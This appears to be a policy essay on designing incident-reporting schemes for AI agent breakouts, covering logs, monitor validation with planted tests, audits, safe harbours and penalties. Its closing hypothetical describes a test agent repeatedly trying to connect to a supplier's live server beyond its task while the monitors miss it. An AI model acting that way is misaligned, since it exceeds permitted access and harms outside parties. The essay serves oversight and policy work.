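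Some of the burden of reporting falls on victims, who did nothing wrong, so the operator should accept a two-line report from them. Victims also may not know whose agent was involved. Cloud providers could help identify the owner, but they would object, with some reason, to informing on their customers. They could keep records of connections without the content and hand them over only during an investigation. That would probably require a law, as would protecting every employee who reports.

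### Use one form and publish the results

Factories cut their emissions only after the EPA published the data, and state reporting programs whose data was hard to find had no measurable effect. This is decent evidence for publishing incident reports, though it comes from emissions rather than accidents.

A useful incident form would record the dates when the event happened, when someone noticed it and when the company told those affected. Hoefer points out that the false police tip involved at least three such dates. The form would also cover what the agent did, which safeguards failed, the cause and the planned fix. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to public policy purposes. By that test, the form should leave out any question whose answer no official, insurer or engineer will use.

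Publishing incident reports could help attackers, and the embarrassment could discourage companies from reporting. The form could have a short public part and a confidential technical part, with publication of the public part delayed by perhaps 90 days if the weakness hasn't been fixed. Hiding the company's name seems less worthwhile in such a small industry. The operator should also avoid ranking companies by their number of incidents.

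Developers would bear most of the cost of writing reports, but a common form could save them money if several governments accepted it. CSET (2025) notes that only a few independent databases of AI incidents exist, and that they rely mainly on news stories and other public reports.

### Keep logs and test the monitors

Emissions schemes offer only indirect evidence for this feature, mainly from the methane leaks that companies' reports left out.

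The duty would be to record what agents do during training, testing and internal use, and to keep the records for at least a year. Developers have taken about two or three months to notice some incidents, so a year leaves a reasonable margin. Storage is affordable for these companies. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, the 50 petabytes in OpenAI's review would cost:

50,000 × $20 = $1 million a month

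Searching them is the expensive part.

Having logs doesn't mean that anyone notices what is in them. The federal practices therefore include validating the monitors. A developer could plant fake breakouts in its records and publish the share that its monitors catch. That would correct the misleading comparison between developers C and D, who had 40 incidents each but published 30 and four. If planted tests showed that C catches 75 percent and D catches 10 percent, readers could work out:

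- C: 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40
- D: 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40

Real breakouts may be harder to spot than planted ones, so these estimates would often be too low, but D would no longer look seven times as safe.

Companies may resist keeping logs that could later be used against them in court. That risk is real, but it is also a reason to specify by law what they must keep, because a cautious lawyer could otherwise reasonably advise keeping less.

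### Give it money and a legal home

The 1605(b) registry cost $665,000 a year and still closed when the Energy Information Administration's budget was cut. An AI reporting office would need more expensive staff. If it employed 20 people at $300,000 each, and six developers split the bill, each would pay:

20 × $300,000 ÷ 6 = $1 million

A leading developer would barely notice that cost. An office that depends on a few companies for its budget might be reluctant to annoy them, so a statute should set the fee. New York's law already makes large developers pay a share.

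The office that receives the reports also matters. NASA was well suited to collecting aviation reports partly because it couldn't punish pilots. The closest federal equivalent for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. But officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raises doubts about that independence. A developer might hesitate to send an unflattering report to an office that answers to politicians, or might expect its political allies to suppress it.

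Legal protection can also run out. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the core protections for companies sharing information came from a 2015 law authorised only until 30 September. That law was still close to expiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Companies will probably send fewer reports if they have to ask their lawyers every few months whether reports are still protected.

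A statute forces officials to explain themselves before they end a mandatory program, but it doesn't fully protect the program. EPA interrupted one just by moving its deadlines.

### Check a sample and investigate the worst cases

Climate Leaders is the main emissions precedent for checking reports on site, but it's hard to say how much EPA's visits improved the data.

For AI, an outside reviewer could pick log files at random and look for reportable events that the company left out. Suppose one in ten of the files that monitors flagged contains such an event. The chance that a sample of 20 includes at least one is:

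1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

If only one file in a hundred does, the chance falls to 18 percent, and the reviewer would need to check about 300 files to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling therefore works well against widespread careless reporting but would probably miss a company that hides one very bad week.

Serious cases need a full investigation by someone the developer didn't choose. The Hugging Face inquiry shows that outsiders can usefully investigate a frontier developer, but it needed OpenAI's consent. Developers could pay for routine sampling and a public body for investigations, so that investigators aren't paid by the company they're investigating.

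Finding independent investigators may be the hardest part. The people who understand these systems often work for the developers, used to work for them, or hope to. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising these conflicts of interest. That would help, but some conflicts will remain because the field is so small.

### Say what happens to a company that doesn't report

Climate Leaders had no written policy for companies that missed deadlines. No voluntary emissions scheme tested serious penalties, so the case for them rests mostly on theory and common sense.

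A voluntary scheme could publish the names of late reporters after 30 days and expel them after 90. It could also require a deposit. IAPS has suggested a bond-like system in which developers pay before joining and get the money back in stages if they take part in good faith. A deposit of $50 million, returned over five years, would put $10 million a year at risk.

Another possibility is an insurer that the AI companies own together, which Dattani (2026) proposes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The insurer would enforce standards, and members would review each other's incidents. Each company could lose money through its rivals' carelessness, so it might review their incidents with unusual care, although the companies might also agree to review each other leniently.

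These measures punish only companies that joined. A public list of developers reduces this problem because it also names those that haven't joined, but fining them requires a law. The penalty should be for missing or false reports, never for the number of incidents, because penalizing incidents would discourage companies from looking for them.

### Protect companies that report early

Good evidence supports a safe harbour for individual pilots, but very little supports one for companies. It is therefore last on this list, although companies would probably put it first.

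Suppose an incident would normally lead to a $10 million fine. A company that hides it has a 20 percent chance of being caught and, if caught, would pay the fine plus another $10 million for hiding it.

- Reporting costs $10 million.
- Hiding costs 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million on average.

A company that cared only about money would hide the incident unless the regulator waived more than 60 percent of the fine. But if reports from victims and employees raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, hiding would cost $12 million on average, and the company would report without a waiver. Better outside sources therefore reduce the leniency a government has to offer.

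In November the White House task force recommended that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America, summarising a think tank's newsletter, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, such as banks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, describes relief for AI companies that disclose their own incidents. If Newsroom America's account is right, the recommendation would do little for a developer whose AI agent carried out an attack.

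Elsewhere in the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded much less generous when he told AI labs in September that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He has a point, because a company shouldn't escape paying for damage by reporting it candidly. A narrow safe harbour could waive some regulatory fines for companies that report within, say, 72 hours of noticing an incident. It would leave victims free to sue, and wouldn't cover deliberate concealment or recklessness. The public would still give up some punishment in exchange for information, so a two-year trial that counts the reports would be sensible.

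### What GovAI, Carnegie and others recommend

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 is the closest existing proposal to this set of features. It recommends that policymakers:

1. expand mandatory reporting to include near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible
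5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth recommendation would have helped Hugging Face, which announced its break-in without naming a culprit. The seventh goes beyond anything in the emissions schemes, where the operator's job ended once the report was in the database. The list leaves out nil reports and secure funding, two of the clearer lessons from 1605(b).

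In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's law, Ziosi and twelve colleagues are more cautious about timing. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Their answer is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They want California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and they treat how to sort the reports as a choice that officials still have to make well. One of the thirteen now works at the California office that receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic.

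GovAI and the Carnegie group agree on the direction but differ in emphasis. GovAI wants lawmakers to rewrite the reporting rules and extend them to near misses, while the Carnegie group puts more weight on carrying out the existing law and learning from it. GovAI has the better case on near misses. California's threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach, so the state won't learn much from reports made under its present definition.

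Other proposals disagree about how much to compel:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) favours a federal hub for voluntary reports, which the government could use to write standards where it needs them.
- Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want a mixed system.
- A House bill from June 2026 would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
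- Australia has agreed to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, but has no rule or start date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary schemes are quick to set up. OpenAI published its reporting framework eleven days after admitting that it had kept quiet about the wiki incident. The House bill has not become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.

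Voluntary systems can also produce better reports. No law required anything as detailed as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach or the two reports on Trajectory's test. A company that must report may disclose only what its lawyers say the statute requires.

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that nobody yet knows how to define a reportable incident. California defined a critical safety incident in 2025, but most of the 2026 breakouts fell outside that definition. The operator of a voluntary system could have changed its reporting form within weeks. Neely adds that private bodies have often acted before governments. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to assess which ships were likely to sink, decades before governments regulated ships, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry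 to Police Itself* (2026) describes founders and investors in San Francisco welcoming the White House's hands-off approach, though they have an obvious interest in it.

These are good reasons to run a voluntary scheme now, but weaker reasons to have nothing else. The insurers behind Lloyd's Register had their own money at risk, which the operator of an AI registry wouldn't. Flexible definitions can also last too long, as they did under 1605(b), where companies chose their own baselines for over a decade. And a legal minimum doesn't have to end candid reporting. American pilots still volunteer thousands of candid reports, even though accident reports are compulsory.

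Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, takes a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026). He calls voluntary commitments a start but argues for enforceable standards and independent oversight. A sensible compromise would be to give the voluntary scheme a fixed term, perhaps two years, and use its reports to write the legal definitions. Climate Leaders unintentionally did something similar when it helped inform EPA's mandatory rules.

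### What a voluntary scheme can do by itself

| Feature | Possible without a law | Needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-company scope | Make it a condition of membership | Cover companies that don't join |
| List and nil reports | Publish the list and mark who hasn't filed | Compel filing |
| Fixed triggers | Agree on one definition | Keep companies from leaving when it becomes inconvenient |
| Outside reports | Accept them from anyone | Protect all employees, obtain cloud records |
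| Common form | Adopt and publish it | Make state and federal agencies accept it |
| Logs | Set a standard for members | Punish a company that deletes them |
| Checks and investigations | Carry them out by invitation | Enter and see records without consent |
| Consequences | Expulsion, lost deposits, dearer insurance | Fines |
| Safe harbour | Agencies promise restraint | Limit lawsuits, bind later administrations |
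| Funding | Membership fees | A fee that companies can't withhold |

The middle column is longer than the history of 1605(b) might suggest, but almost everything in it depends on companies choosing to join, and stricter rules could put them off. People usually cite the 2006 revision of 1605(b) as evidence of that risk. However, a three-year gap and other problems make the revision's effect hard to isolate, and Climate Leaders grew while asking for much more.

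Losing some members can be worth it. Suppose every developer joins a lax scheme and reports 20 percent of its incidents, while members of a strict scheme report 80 percent. The strict scheme collects more reports as long as its members have more than this share of all incidents:

0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 25 percent

Both reporting rates are invented, and the developers that leave may be the ones with the most to hide. Still, the strict scheme could lose quite a few members before it collected fewer reports than the looser one.

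An operator could lose fewer companies by offering a basic level of membership without outside checks. Even basic members should have to report on the whole company and file nil reports, because without those two rules the scheme would go back to collecting only what companies chose to send. The operator could also offer members something useful in return, such as an early private warning when another developer finds a new kind of breakout, much as EPA offered 80 hours of free help. Developers that fear looking worse than their rivals could promise to join once a certain number of those rivals have. If a leading company still refuses, lawmakers will have some evidence of how far voluntary reporting can go.

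### One near miss on two forms

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that repairs software. On 3 March the agent can't find a file it needs. It gets the address of a supplier's live server from an old document and tries to connect 60 times overnight. A network filter blocks every attempt. The developer had installed the filter a week earlier on this group of test machines, but not on its other five.

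The developer's monitors miss all of this. On 12 March the cloud provider's staff ask about the blocked connections. The developer then searches its logs and finds three similar attempts that quarter on machines without a filter. Those failed only because the servers happened to be switched off. The developer's agents completed 200,000 runs that quarter.

On a form like the original 1605(b), the developer could report the filter as a project and leave the company-wide page blank. It would choose a hypothetical baseline in which all 60 connections had succeeded, and claim 60 prevented intrusions. An executive would sign the form, and a desk reviewer would find no arithmetic errors.

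| | Form like 1605(b) | Proposed form |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | One successful filter | Four near misses |
| Main figure | 60 intrusions prevented | 20 near misses per million runs |
| The other five groups of machines | Optional | No filter at the time, with a date for installing one |
| Who noticed, and when | Optional | The cloud provider, after nine days |
| Quality of monitoring | Optional | Caught 30 of 50 planted breakouts, missed all four real attempts |
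| Second source | None | The cloud provider's own report |

The rate in the last column is 4 ÷ 200,000, or 20 per million. Everything in the middle column is true, but a reader would think the developer had its agents well under control. From the other form, readers would learn that luck had stopped three of the four attempts, and engineers at other companies could check their own test machines for missing filters and old documents containing live addresses.

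The developer could also decide not to report the incident. Nobody would notice under the 1605(b) rules, because nobody expected a report. Under the proposed rules, the developer would have to sign a false nil report, knowing that the cloud provider might have reported the incident.

If the cloud provider's staff had never looked, the developer would not have known about the four attempts and would have filed a nil report in good faith. The only warning on the form would have been that the developer's monitors missed 20 of the 50 planted breakouts.
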